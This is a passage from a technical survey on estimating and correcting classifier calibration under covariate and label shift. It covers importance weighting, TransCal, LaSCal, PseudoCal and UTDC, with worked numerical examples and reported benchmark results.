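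Dong and colleagues give an example in which the inputs shift and the averages do not. Each input is a single number x. Source inputs follow a bell curve centered on −0.5 and target inputs one centered on 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model gives class 1 a probability of 1 − x²/4, while its true chance is 1 − |x|/2. (These formulas give valid probabilities only from −2 to 2, so the example needs the inputs to stay in that range.)

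The model gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 at x = −1 and at x = 1. Of the inputs given this probability, 73% are at −1 in the source domain and 73% are at 1 in the target domain. The true chance of class 1 is 0.5 at both points, so half of these inputs belong to class 1 in either domain. At every other probability, the share of inputs in class 1 is also the same in both domains, because the model's probability and the true chance are both symmetric around zero.

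The model in this example is badly calibrated, since it gives 0.75 where the true probability is 0.5. The relationship between its probabilities and the outcomes carries over to the target, including the errors. Dong and colleagues say that under their condition the target can be calibrated as well as the source, but if the source calibration is imperfect, the calibration error can be larger on the target. Suppose a model is right on 80% of its answers at confidence 0.90 and is calibrated at every other confidence level. If 10% of source answers and 60% of target answers have confidence 0.90, its ECE rises from 0.01 on the source to 0.06 on the target, even though the condition holds.

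Unlabelled data show which inputs receive each confidence, but not how likely the model is to be right on them. In the symmetric example, the true chance of class 1 could instead be 0.3 at x = −1 and 0.7 at x = 1, with the same inputs and model. The share of class 1 among inputs the model gives probability 0.75 would then be 41% in the source domain and 59% in the target domain. The condition would fail even though the unlabelled data had not changed.

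Labelled source data can help fill this gap. Dong and colleagues train an extra output layer on source labels to estimate the chance of each class given the input, then use those estimates in a training loss described in a later section. The estimates are least reliable where source examples are rare. At x = 2, for example, inputs are about seven times as common in the target domain as in the source domain. A layer that estimated these chances perfectly would itself be a calibrated classifier, so there would be little reason to keep the original model's probabilities.

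Source labels also cannot show whether a model is calibrated on the target if covariate shift does not hold. If two hospitals differ only in how they label ambiguous X-rays, the averages estimated from the first hospital's labels would match perfectly at every confidence, but the model's confidence on those X-rays would still be wrong at the second hospital.

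## How can labelled source data be reweighted to estimate calibration in the target domain?

When covariate shift does hold, engineers can estimate calibration in the target domain from source labels. They count a labelled source case more heavily if cases like it are more common in the target domain. The importance weight of an input x is

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) is how common x is in the source domain and q(x) is how common it is in the target domain. An input that is five times as common in the target domain has a weight of 5.

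### Why weighting works

Let ℓ(x, y) be a loss that can be computed for one case at a time, such as the log loss or the squared error. Its average in the target domain is

Σ q(x) × q(y | x) × ℓ(x, y), summed over all inputs x and labels y.

Under covariate shift, q(y | x) equals p(y | x). Making that substitution, then multiplying and dividing by p(x), gives

Σ p(x) × p(y | x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x, y).

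The reweighted loss is the average of w(x) × ℓ(x, y) over the source domain, so it requires labels only from that domain. Pampari and Ermon derive it for the losses used to fit a calibration map.

The derivation requires covariate shift to hold and every input that occurs in the target domain to occur in the source domain too, since otherwise it would divide by p(x) = 0. Even when both conditions hold, a weighted estimate can fail because the weights are wrong. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not conclude from one failed attempt at weighting that the probability of each label given the input has changed.

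Suppose that 90% of source images are clear and 10% are blurred, while the target domain has equal numbers of each. A two-class model always has confidence 0.90. It correctly classifies 95% of clear images and 60% of blurred ones in both domains. The weight is 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 for clear images and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for blurred ones. Here is the calculation for 1,000 labelled source images.

| | Clear | Blurred | Total |
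|---|---|---|---|
| Source images | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 855 | 60 | 915 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 5 | |
| Weighted images | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted right answers | 475 | 300 | 775 |

The model's source accuracy is 0.915, so it is underconfident there by 0.015. The weighted accuracy is 0.775, which matches the true target accuracy and shows that the model is overconfident by 0.125 in the target domain.

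The weights also raise the fitted temperature from 0.92 to 1.78. The unweighted temperature raises the confidence to 0.915 and increases the target error, while the weighted one lowers the confidence to 0.775.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because half of it now comes from a tenth of the images. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = number of cases / average of w².

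In the example, the average of w² over the source images is 0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5² = 2.78, so 100 labelled source images count as about 36 labelled target images.

### Getting the weights from a classifier

Nobody knows p(x) or q(x) for real images, but engineers know which domain each image came from, so they can train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to tell source images from target images.

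Take equal numbers of source and target images and let g(x) be the probability that image x came from the source. Among all copies of x in the mixture, the share from the source is p(x) / [p(x) + q(x)], which equals 1 / [1 + w(x)]. Rearranging gives

w(x) = 1 / g(x) − 1.

In the example, a perfect domain classifier would give clear images a 0.643 probability of coming from the source and blurred images 0.167. These probabilities produce the correct weights, 0.56 for clear images and 5 for blurred ones.

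The domain classifier has to be well calibrated, and small errors matter most when g(x) is near zero. If it gave blurred images 0.10 instead of 0.167, their weight would be 9. The 1,000 source images would then have 1,015 weighted right answers, an impossible accuracy of 101.5%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of images (self-normalisation) lowers the estimate to 0.725, which is 0.05 too low. Engineers can check the domain classifier's calibration in both domains.

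### Park and colleagues' bound

Park and colleagues' method, which later papers call CPCS after the paper's title, relies on the fact that the squared calibration error is never larger than the Brier score. The weighted source data can be used to estimate the Brier score in the target domain, so minimising the weighted score should also limit the calibration error there.

The weights are only estimates, however, so they also worked out how much harm errors in the weights could do. Let ŵ(x) be the estimated weight, let U be the largest true weight, and let D be the domain classifier's squared error minus the lowest error that any domain classifier could have. Then

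squared calibration error in the target ≤ source average of [ŵ(x) + 1/2] × squared error + (1 + U)⁴ × D.

This bound is usually too loose to guarantee anything. In the example with blurred images, U is 5, so (1 + U)⁴ is 1,296. Even if D were only 0.002, the last term would be 2.6, which is above 2, the maximum Brier score over all classes.

Park and colleagues instead turn the bound into a calibration method. They train the domain classifier, calibrate it with temperature scaling, and then choose the main model's temperature by minimising the weighted squared error. The extra 1/2 distorts this last step because it mixes in some of the unweighted source loss. Even with perfect weights, the model in the example would get a confidence of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.775.

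Large weights make the bound worse, so the method also trains an extra layer of features that the domain classifier finds hard to tell apart. In tests on unadapted networks, these features sometimes reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) much more than the weights did. When the networks moved from DSLR pictures to Amazon product photos, the ECE was 66.2% with a source-fitted temperature, 65.9% with weighting, 21.4% with the learned features alone and 21.3% with both. But from USPS to MNIST digits, weighting alone reduced the ECE from 36.9% to 7.7%, while the combination reduced it only to 10.6%.

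The estimated weights also changed a lot when Park and colleagues repeated the training on the same data. In the shift from MNIST digits to photographed house numbers, the ECE averaged 8.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. Most of the weights were close to zero, so the result depended on a few source images and on how well each run estimated their weights.

### Weighted temperature scaling

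Pampari and Ermon use a simpler method. They multiply the log loss of each labelled source case by that case's weight, then fit the temperature as usual. The log loss is an average over single cases, so the identity applies to it exactly. The same weighting works for Platt scaling, which they implement as a logistic regression on the model's outputs.

The first test used known weights. The source data contained two CIFAR-10 classes in a ratio of 1 to 4, and the target data contained them in a ratio of 4 to 1, so the weight was 4 for the first class and 0.25 for the second. A temperature fitted on source data without weights left an ECE of 12.4%. Weighting the source data reduced it to 3.0%, almost as low as the 2.7% from a temperature fitted on target labels.

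Strictly, changing the class ratio is label shift. It is also covariate shift only if each picture's class is unambiguous, which is roughly true of these photographs. The experiment therefore shows that weighting works when the weights are right, but it gives little evidence of how well weighting works on a new kind of image.

Pampari and Ermon then added random noise to the true weights. With enough noise, weighted calibration became worse than no recalibration. With very few labelled source cases, it could also be worse than unweighted calibration.

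For real changes of domain, the weights had to be estimated with a domain classifier trained on the adapted network's features, and were then self-normalised. For CDAN models on the 12 Office-Home transfers, weighted temperature scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling fitted to unweighted source data in six transfers and a higher ECE in the other six. In five of the 12, it left the ECE higher than it was before recalibration. Weighting helped Platt scaling more consistently, lowering the ECE in 11 transfers and leaving it unchanged in the last.

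### TransCal

TransCal, a method from Wang and colleagues, applies the weights to the ECE itself. It estimates the weights by logistic regression on the adapted model's features, then searches for the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE. It also corrects for large weights and for noise.

The identity covers averages of losses on single cases, and the ECE is not such an average. An answer given with confidence 0.90 has a gap of 0.10 if it is right and 0.90 if it is wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model, these gaps average 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18, although its ECE is zero. Wang and colleagues' formula nevertheless treats the ECE as a loss on single images by multiplying each image's weight by an ECE.

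The weights can still be used if the absolute value is taken after averaging within each bin. For each bin, engineers can calculate the weighted accuracy, the weighted average confidence and the weighted share of cases, because all of these come from averages over single cases. They can then multiply each bin's absolute gap between accuracy and confidence by its share of cases and add up the results. The example with blurred images has only one bin, so the estimate is |0.775 − 0.90| = 0.125, which is the correct value. Chance inflates absolute gaps even with perfect weights, so this estimate is biased, whereas Wang and colleagues describe theirs as unbiased. The inflation is greater when the effective sample size is low.

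A few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so Wang and colleagues replace each weight w with w^λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 leaves the weights unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes them all 1 and gives the ordinary source ECE. TransCal chooses the λ and temperature that together give the lowest estimated ECE.

Changing λ changes the estimate of calibration error but not the model itself, so the value of λ that gives the lowest estimate may not give an accurate one. In the example, the weighted accuracy falls from 0.915 to 0.775 as λ rises from 0 to 1. At λ = 0.18 it equals the model's confidence of 0.90, so the estimated ECE is zero and the model appears to need no recalibration, although its true ECE in the target domain is 0.125.

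Any temperature that puts the confidence between 0.775 and 0.915 would look perfectly calibrated for some λ. With many bins, a single exponent can seldom remove every gap, so the problem is probably milder on real data, but the search still tends to select exponents that hide errors.

Wang and colleagues justify the exponent with a bound much like Park and colleagues', which is smaller when the largest weight is smaller. But that largest weight has to cover the true weights as well as the estimated ones, and shrinking the estimates does not change the true weights. One reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper made the related point that limiting the weights may introduce bias, even if it reduces the total error.

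Control variates correct for noise in the estimate by using a quantity whose true average is known. The weights should average 1 over the source domain, since they convert one set of proportions that add up to 1 into another. If they average more than 1 in a sample, the sample contains too many cases with large weights, and the estimate can be adjusted.

Suppose that a sample of 100 source images happens to contain 20 blurred ones instead of 10. The model gets 8 of those wrong and 4 of the 80 clear ones. The weighted error rate is (8 × 5 + 4 × 0.56) / 100 = 0.42, far above the true target error rate of 0.225. But the average weight in this sample is 1.44, and the weighted error rises by about 0.44 for each unit of average weight. Subtracting 0.44 × 0.44 brings the estimate back to 0.225. (The correction is this exact only because the example has just two kinds of image.)

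TransCal applies this correction after shrinking the weights, but still assumes that they average 1. With λ = 0.5, their true average in the example would be 0.89, so the correction adjusts for a systematic difference as if it were sampling error.

The other control variate is whether the model answers correctly for each source image. Its true average is the model's source accuracy, but Wang and colleagues use the model's confidence instead, assuming the model is perfectly calibrated on source data. That assumption can be badly wrong, since Penso and Goldberger's adapted models were clearly overconfident on source images. If the model is overconfident there, its accuracy will be lower than its confidence in almost every sample, and the method will wrongly correct for the gap as if it were sampling noise.

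These objections do not mean that TransCal performs badly. With CDAN on nine Office-Home transfers, the full method had an average ECE of 13.5%, compared with 16.8% for a source-fitted temperature. Removing the exponent raised TransCal's ECE to 14.5%, and removing the control variates raised it to 18.6%, so the weights and exponent alone did worse than no weighting at all. The control variate that assumes a calibrated source model may not be the useful part, however. For MDD on the transfer from art to product photos, the ECE was 12.1% without control variates, 9.6% with the weights as the only one, and 11.4% with both in sequence. (A later section compares TransCal's results with those of newer methods.)

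### When the domains barely overlap

The effective sample size can shrink quickly as the domains move apart. Suppose each input is a single number that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both domains. If the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart, the average of w² is e^(d²). 100 source cases then count as 37 at a distance of 1 and as fewer than two at a distance of 2. At a distance of 3, even 8,000 cases count as about one.

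Photographs and sketches differ much more than this, so a good domain classifier can distinguish them almost perfectly. It gives nearly every source image a probability close to 1 of coming from the source, which makes nearly every weight close to zero. Self-normalisation scales these weights up again, but the differences between them mostly reflect the classifier's errors.

All three methods from 2020 estimate weights from a network's features rather than from raw images. Domain-invariant features, which look similar in both domains, overlap more, so the weights are smaller and the estimates less noisy. Pampari and Ermon note that the difference between the domains' features never quite reaches zero, so they expect weighting to improve calibration but not make it perfect.

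A more serious difficulty arises when engineers compute the weights from features. Covariate shift then has to hold for the features, meaning that images with the same features must have the same chance of each label in both domains. If the features leave out whether an image is blurred, the two domains in the example would look identical and every weight would be 1. The estimated target accuracy would then be 0.915, while the true accuracy is 0.775.

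Adversarial training tries to remove information that reveals the domain from a model's features. If it succeeds completely, every source example gets the same weight, and weighted calibration becomes the same as source-fitted calibration. This may be one reason weighting made little consistent difference to Pampari and Ermon's CDAN models.

Recent work has tried to estimate large weights more reliably. Most earlier theory assumed that weights have a known upper limit, but in the bell-curve example they have none. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, start by comparing the target domain with a mixture of both domains. For an equal mixture, this relative weight is

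r(x) = q(x) / [0.5 p(x) + 0.5 q(x)] = 2w(x) / [w(x) + 1],

which can never exceed 2. They estimate r, cap it slightly below 2, and convert it back with w = r / (2 − r). The cap rises as the amount of unlabelled data grows, so that in the end it removes nothing.

Converting r to a weight magnifies small errors when the weight is large. A true weight of 50 corresponds to r = 1.96. If the estimate of r is 1.94, which is 1% too low, the converted weight is 32. Liu and colleagues therefore need a lot of unlabelled data to reduce the error. Under the weakest smoothness condition they allow, their best guarantee requires the number of unlabelled cases to grow with the square of the number of labelled ones. Leaving constants aside, 1,000 labelled cases would require a million unlabelled ones.

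Their theorems are about predicting a number with squared loss, and they do not test calibration. Better weights would help correct calibration where the domains overlap a little, but they would not raise the effective sample size, because even perfect weights can only change how much each of the few relevant source labels counts.

### One weight for each class

Under label shift, the weights depend on the class and not on the image:

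w_k = (frequency of class k in the target) / (frequency of class k in the source).

A case with input x and label k has target frequency q(k) × q(x | k). Under label shift, q(x | k) equals p(x | k), so the target frequency is the case's source frequency multiplied by w_k = q(k) / p(k). This requires every class that occurs in the target to occur in the source too. Engineers have to estimate only one weight per class, which is much easier than estimating one for every possible image.

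Engineers can use these weights and Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities of a classifier that is calibrated on the source. The new probability of each class is its old probability multiplied by w_k, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In an example from *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), class 1 makes up half of the source cases and 80% of the target cases. The weights are 1.6 for class 1 and 0.4 for class 0, so a probability of 0.50 for class 1 becomes 0.80. In a simulation, recalibrating with estimated weights gave almost the same result as using the exact ones.

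### Estimating the new class frequencies

The two hospitals in the previous section show how engineers can find the frequencies without target labels. At the first hospital, X-rays were cloudy for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and the classifier answered "ill" whenever an X-ray was cloudy. At the second hospital, 36% of X-rays were cloudy. If a share s of its patients is ill, then

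0.9 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.36,

so s is 0.10. Half of the first hospital's patients were ill, which makes the weight 0.2 for ill patients and 1.8 for healthy ones.

With more classes, this becomes a set of equations based on the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes this method, called black box shift estimation, and a variant that pulls the weights towards 1 to reduce noise. Both work with badly calibrated classifiers because they can use the classifier's answers without its confidence scores. They require a confusion matrix that can be inverted, which in the example means that cloudy X-rays must be more common in one group than in the other.

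The equations can sometimes show that label shift does not hold. If only 20% of the second hospital's X-rays were cloudy, the solution would be a disease rate of −17%, which is impossible. A sensible solution, such as the 10% here, does not prove that label shift holds.

The main alternative uses the full probabilities. Saerens and colleagues introduced it in 2002 as an application of expectation maximisation (EM). Starting from the source class frequencies, it corrects each target case's probabilities with Bayes' rule. It then averages the corrected probabilities to get new class frequencies, and repeats both steps until the frequencies settle.

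The classifier at the first hospital gives cloudy X-rays a 0.75 probability of illness and clear ones 0.125. At the second hospital, where 36% of X-rays are cloudy, the average probability is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.125 = 0.35, so the first round lowers the estimated disease rate from 50% to 35%. Later rounds lower it to 27%, 22% and 19%, and it eventually settles at the correct 10%.

EM needs a calibrated classifier, though. Suppose the classifier gave the same answers but was overconfident, assigning a probability of illness of 0.95 to cloudy X-rays and 0.05 to clear ones. EM would then estimate a disease rate of 34%. The confusion matrix would still give 10%, because the answers have not changed.

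Garg and colleagues proved that, given enough data, EM finds the target domain's class frequencies if the classifier has canonical calibration on the source domain and an invertible confusion matrix. They also give a case in which calibration is necessary. With limited data, the error in the weights comes partly from the size of the target sample and partly from the classifier's miscalibration. More target data reduces only the first part.

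The EM approach requires the classifier to be calibrated only on the source domain, where labels are available. Garg and colleagues calibrated it with bias-corrected temperature scaling, which fits a temperature and a separate offset for each class. With this calibration, the EM approach had between a half and a tenth of the confusion-matrix method's mean squared error, depending on the size of the shift. They attribute the advantage to information lost in the confusion matrix, which treats all "ill" answers alike, whether the classifier was nearly certain or close to undecided.

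In *Calibration-Aware Online Adaptation under Label Shift* (2026), Jeong, An and colleagues study a stream of unlabelled cases whose class frequencies differ from those in training. They use a separate, calibrated classifier only to estimate the frequencies, because the main classifier may be of a kind that cannot fit the data well. Engineers can also use the weights calculated from such estimates to retrain the classifier, as *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) points out.

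### Estimating the calibration error under label shift

With the class weights in hand, Popordanoska and colleagues showed in 2023 how to estimate the calibration error on unlabelled target data. For each class k and each bin of predicted probabilities, they estimate

share of class k in the bin = w_k × (share of all source cases that are in the bin and belong to class k) / (share of all target cases in the bin).

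The numerator uses source labels, while the denominator needs only the model's predictions on target cases. Of the 1,000 source patients, 450 were ill and had cloudy X-rays. Ill patients have a weight of 0.2, and 36% of target patients have cloudy X-rays, so the estimated probability of illness for a target patient with a cloudy X-ray is 0.2 × 0.45 / 0.36 = 0.25. The classifier's probability of 0.75 is therefore too high by 0.50. Averaging such gaps over the target cases gives the estimated calibration error. With enough data, this estimate approaches the true value, provided that label shift holds and the estimated weights approach the true weights.

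Popordanoska and colleagues tested this method on photographs from wildlife cameras and on Amazon reviews, after resampling the test data so that all classes were equally common. These are some of their results for a class-wise calibration error based on squared gaps, averaged over classes and multiplied by 100.

| Data and model | Source error | True target error | Estimate without target labels |
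|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.92 | 2.27 | 2.02 |
| Reviews, BERT | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| Wildlife, ResNet-50 | 0.66 | 0.99 | 1.13 |
| Wildlife, ViT-Large | 0.75 | 1.08 | 1.38 |

For all eight models tested on these two datasets, the estimate was closer to the true target error than the source error was. The improvement was very small for ViT-Large. The estimates were too high for all four wildlife models and too low for three of the four review models.

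They also varied the class ratio on Camelyon17, a set of pathology images with and without tumours. The source had five negative images for every positive one, and the target ranged from the same ratio to four positives for every negative. The estimates followed the true error closely throughout but grew more variable as the shift increased. On another dataset, the weights became unreliable when a class had fewer than 20 source cases.

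In all these experiments, the researchers created the shift by resampling images or reviews from the same collection, so the label shift assumption held by design. The results are good evidence that the estimator works when this assumption is true. Data from a second hospital with a different scanner would violate it, and the estimator does not detect such violations.

### LaSCal

Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues used the estimator to calibrate models in *LaSCal* (2024). They estimate the class weights, then choose the temperature that gives the lowest estimated class-wise error on the unlabelled target data. Unlike TransCal's exponent, the weights stay fixed while the temperature varies, so the search cannot lower the estimated error by changing the weights.

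The table compares LaSCal with a temperature fitted on source data and with EM-BCTS, which calibrates the model on source labels before estimating the class frequencies with EM. Each figure is averaged over four models. The errors are again based on squared gaps and multiplied by 100, but are now summed over classes.

| Dataset | No recalibration | Source-fitted temperature | EM-BCTS | LaSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
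| CIFAR-10, uneven classes in the source | 10.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven classes in the source | 70.5 | 28.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 19.2 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 19.4 | 17.3 | 19.3 | 14.7 |

LaSCal improved on the source-fitted temperature on every dataset, but CIFAR-100 was the only one where its average calibration error was lower than every other method's. EM-BCTS was slightly better on CIFAR-10 and the reviews, and TransCal matched LaSCal on the wildlife pictures.

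The CIFAR-100 result needs some caution because LaSCal's temperature there was considerably higher than those of related methods, which Popordanoska and colleagues suspect is due to the optimisation process. A very high temperature gives all 100 classes a probability of about 1%. Each class also makes up 1% of the images in this target set, so such a model would have almost no class-wise calibration error even though its probabilities would be nearly useless. The Brier score or the log loss would show whether that happened.

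Top-label calibration improved less. For a small version of RoBERTa on the reviews, the ECE was 19.1% before recalibration, 3.5% with either a temperature fitted on source data or EM-BCTS, and 2.8% with LaSCal.

Popordanoska and colleagues also tested LaSCal when label shift was not the only change. They used reviews by new users and pictures from cameras in new places, and changed the class frequencies as well. LaSCal still did much better than a temperature fitted on source data for all the models, so the label-shift assumption does not have to hold exactly. On the tumour images, the estimator needed around 4,000 cases to be accurate. With fewer, it tended to overestimate the calibration error, which is safer than underestimating it when someone is deciding whether to trust a model.

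## How can calibration be estimated from the unlabelled target data?

Reweighting source labels helps only if the model's accuracy on the source images that look most like target images is close to its accuracy on the target. Penso and Goldberger checked this on the transfer from art to clip art in Office-Home. They used a domain classifier to sort the labelled art images into five equal groups by how much they resembled clip art. The model was about equally accurate on all five groups, so giving more weight to the most similar images would hardly have changed the estimate.

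Other methods start from the target images. Engineers can run the model on these images and record its confidence, so they only need to estimate how often the model is right at each confidence level.

### Why pseudo-labels are not enough

Using the model's own predictions as labels counts every prediction as correct. The best temperature is then close to zero, which pushes every confidence to 1, as explained in the first section.

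Hu and colleagues tried this on nine adapted models. In each case the ECE was almost exactly equal to the model's error rate, as it must be when every answer has a confidence of 1. For a CDAN model adapted from DomainNet's photographs to its clip art, accuracy was 53.0% and ECE rose from 9.8% to 47.0%. Keeping only the most confident pseudo-labels reduced the ECE only slightly, to 45.4%, because each remaining label still matches the prediction it came from.

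### PseudoCal

Hu and colleagues' own method, PseudoCal, builds a labelled set on which the model makes mistakes. It relies on their split of the log loss, explained earlier, in which right answers lower the best temperature and wrong answers raise it. A different labelled set should therefore give about the right temperature if the model gets about as many answers right and wrong on it as on the target set.

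The method has five steps.

1. Run the adapted model on a batch of target images and record its predictions as pseudo-labels.
2. Pair each image with another from the batch at random, and drop the pairs whose pseudo-labels are the same.
3. Blend each remaining pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of the first image and 35% of the second.
4. Label each blend with the first image's pseudo-label.
5. Run the model on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.

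Suppose the model classifies one picture as a mug and another as a chair. The blend of the two pictures is 65% mug picture, so its label is "mug". The model's answer for the blend counts as correct if it is "mug" and wrong otherwise.

This method assumes that mistakes are concentrated near the boundaries between classes. If an image is far from any boundary, its prediction should stay the same when the image is blended with a third of another picture, and the original prediction was probably right. Predictions for images near a boundary are more likely to change and less likely to have been right. The method therefore uses whether the prediction changes as a substitute for whether the original prediction was correct, which is unknown without labels.

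The steps need no source data and no further training, so PseudoCal also works after source-free adaptation. The table shows the ECE for three of the nine models, with different ways of making the labelled set. (SHOT is a source-free adaptation method.)

| Labelled set | CDAN, photographs to clip art | MCD, DSLR pictures to product photos | SHOT, ImageNet to sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no recalibration) | 9.8% | 16.4% | 34.7% |
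| Pseudo-labels alone | 47.0% | 32.5% | 65.7% |
| Blends of images with the same pseudo-label | 25.4% | 19.3% | 45.5% |
| Blends at a ratio of 0.51 | 15.2% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| Blends at a ratio of 0.65 (PseudoCal) | 1.5% | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| Real target labels | 1.3% | 2.3% | 4.4% |

Blending images with the same pseudo-label left eight of the nine models worse calibrated than they were without recalibration. Two images that the model classifies as mugs usually make a blend that it also classifies as a mug, so the model makes too few mistakes and the temperature comes out too low. With a blending ratio of 0.51, by contrast, neither image dominates, so the model gets most of the blends wrong and the temperature comes out too high.

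### Do the blends really match the real images?

Hu and colleagues also checked the blends against the true labels. After blending, the prediction stayed the same for 52% of the images that the CDAN model had classified correctly and changed for 72% of those it had misclassified. The blend therefore gave the same result as the real image, right or wrong, in 62% of cases, a fairly weak match.

Overall accuracy doesn't match very well either. By these figures, the model was right on 41% of the blends and 53% of the real images. All nine models were less accurate on the blends, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The lower accuracy should have made the temperatures too high, but most were nearly right.

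The likely explanation is that the model is also less confident on blends. Suppose a two-class model has confidence 0.95 on real images and is right on 75% of them, so the correct temperature is 2.7. If its confidence on blends is only 0.85, an accuracy of 75% on the blends would give a temperature of 1.6, which is much too low. An accuracy of 66% would give 2.6, because the extra mistakes roughly offset the lower confidence.

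How well they cancel depends on the mixing ratio. Hu and colleagues tried ratios from 0.51 to 0.9 with two adaptation methods and found that values between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. They then used 0.65 in every experiment. It worked well on several image collections but may not on X-rays, and checking would require target labels.

### When PseudoCal fails

PseudoCal needs a model that has already learned something about the target domain. Hu and colleagues applied it at several points while using ATDOC to adapt a model from art to clip art.

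| Training step | Accuracy | ECE before PseudoCal | ECE after PseudoCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 21.5% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 4% | 11.1% | 46.1% |
| 10 | 11% | 7.7% | 34.9% |
| 50 | 37% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 46% | 21.5% | 2.9% |

They conclude that PseudoCal becomes ineffective below an accuracy of about 15%, although they measured nothing between 11% and 37%. At step 1, the model was nearly always wrong, and the ECE of 73.9% means that PseudoCal made it very confident. The model must have given the blended images the same wrong answers as the originals.

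Consistent mistakes can make PseudoCal unreliable at higher accuracies too. Suppose a model confidently classifies every clip-art mug as a bucket. A blend that is 65% mug is labelled "bucket", the model predicts "bucket", and PseudoCal counts the prediction as correct. Blending does not reveal these mistakes because they are far from any decision boundary.

PseudoCal may have a different weakness with models trained by DINE, another source-free method. On DomainNet, PseudoCal reduced DINE's average ECE from 21.8% to 12.2%, while SHOT's fell from 17.9% to 6.0% at about the same accuracy. On the ImageNet sketches, where DINE's accuracy was 22%, its ECE fell only from 58.9% to 47.8%. DINE trains its models on blended images, so they have probably learned to handle blends well and make too few mistakes on them.

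PseudoCal can also worsen the calibration of a model that is already fairly well calibrated. On Office-31's transfers to DSLR pictures, it raised ATDOC's ECE from 4.6% to 6.6%.

### Calibration with estimated accuracy

Penso and Goldberger's method, unsupervised target domain calibration (UTDC), estimates the model's accuracy in each confidence bin. Fitting a temperature by adaptive ECE requires only these accuracies, so the method needs no true labels or pseudo-labels for individual images.

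They sort the labelled source images into bins of equal size by confidence and measure the accuracy in each bin. They then estimate the model's overall accuracy on the target images, by one of the methods described below, and rescale:

estimated target accuracy in a bin = source accuracy in that bin × (estimated target accuracy / source accuracy).

Finally, they sort the target images into the same number of equal bins and try many temperatures. They keep the temperature that brings the average confidence in each bin closest to that bin's estimated accuracy.

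In an invented two-class example with three bins, the model is right on 87.5% of source images and its estimated target accuracy is 70%, so the ratio of target to source accuracy is 0.8.

| Bin | Source accuracy | Estimated target accuracy | Target confidence | Target confidence at T = 2.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Middle third | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
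| Highest third | 0.975 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

Before recalibration, the gaps between target confidence and estimated accuracy are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.21, an average of 0.16. The best temperature, about 2.33, reduces the average gap to 0.04. It can't remove the gap completely because the same temperature has to be used for all three bins.

The result depends on the accuracy estimate. If the engineers had estimated 77% when the true accuracy was 70%, they would have chosen a temperature of about 1.64 and left an average gap of 0.09. That is worse than 0.04 but much better than no recalibration.

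On the nine Office-Home transfers with CDAN+E, UTDC's average temperature was 2.50, much closer to the 2.86 fitted on target data than to the 1.87 fitted on source data.

UTDC assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. Suppose instead that the model is right on 70% of the target images in each bin. The overall estimate of 70% would be correct, but UTDC would still choose a temperature of 2.33 and estimate the remaining calibration error as 0.04. The true error would be 0.10, mainly because the most confident third of images would have confidence 0.88 and accuracy 0.70.

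The rescaling can also produce accuracy estimates above 100% when the target domain is easier than the source. If the model in the example were right on 95% of target images, the estimated accuracy in the top bin would be 106%.

Penso's thesis describes the same method in more detail and lists calibration after source-free adaptation as an open problem. UTDC does not solve this problem because it needs labelled source images to measure the accuracy in each bin.

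### Estimating accuracy without labels

Penso and Goldberger tested three ways to estimate the overall target accuracy.

The first method, called Meta, fits a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy on a dataset from the dataset's distance to the source set. Engineers make 50 altered copies of the labelled source set by cropping, flipping or blurring the images. For each copy, they measure the model's accuracy and the distance from the original set, which they calculate by comparing the means and variances of the two sets. If accuracy falls by 8 percentage points for every 10 units of distance, a target set at a distance of 20 should have an accuracy 16 points below the source's. This assumes that a real change of domain lowers accuracy as much as an artificial one at the same distance. Different labelling habits at two hospitals would break the assumption, because they lower accuracy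 without changing the images.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, is simpler. Suppose a model gets 125 of 1,000 source images wrong. Engineers find the confidence threshold, say 0.62, that exactly 125 source images fall below. If 300 of 1,000 target images fall below 0.62, the estimated target accuracy is 70%. Garg and colleagues also use a version based on entropy instead of confidence. In their tests on unadapted models, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

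ATC does not require the confidences to be calibrated. Squaring every confidence in both domains would move the threshold too, so the estimate would stay the same. But ATC requires low confidence to mean the same thing in both domains, and adaptation can change that. If entropy minimisation raised the model's confidence on target images until only 80 fell below 0.62, the estimate would rise to 92% even if no prediction had changed.

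Projection Norm, the third estimator, trains a new model on the target pseudo-labels and measures how far its weights are from the original model's. A larger distance indicates higher error.

The next table shows how far off each estimate was, in percentage points, and the adaptive ECE after UTDC used that estimate. The figures are averages over three adaptation methods.

| | Office-Home | VisDA | DomainNet |
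|---|---|---|---|
| Error of Meta's estimate | 3.3 | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Error of ATC's estimate | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Error of Projection Norm's estimate | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Adaptive ECE before recalibration | 28.4% | 31.6% | 16.7% |
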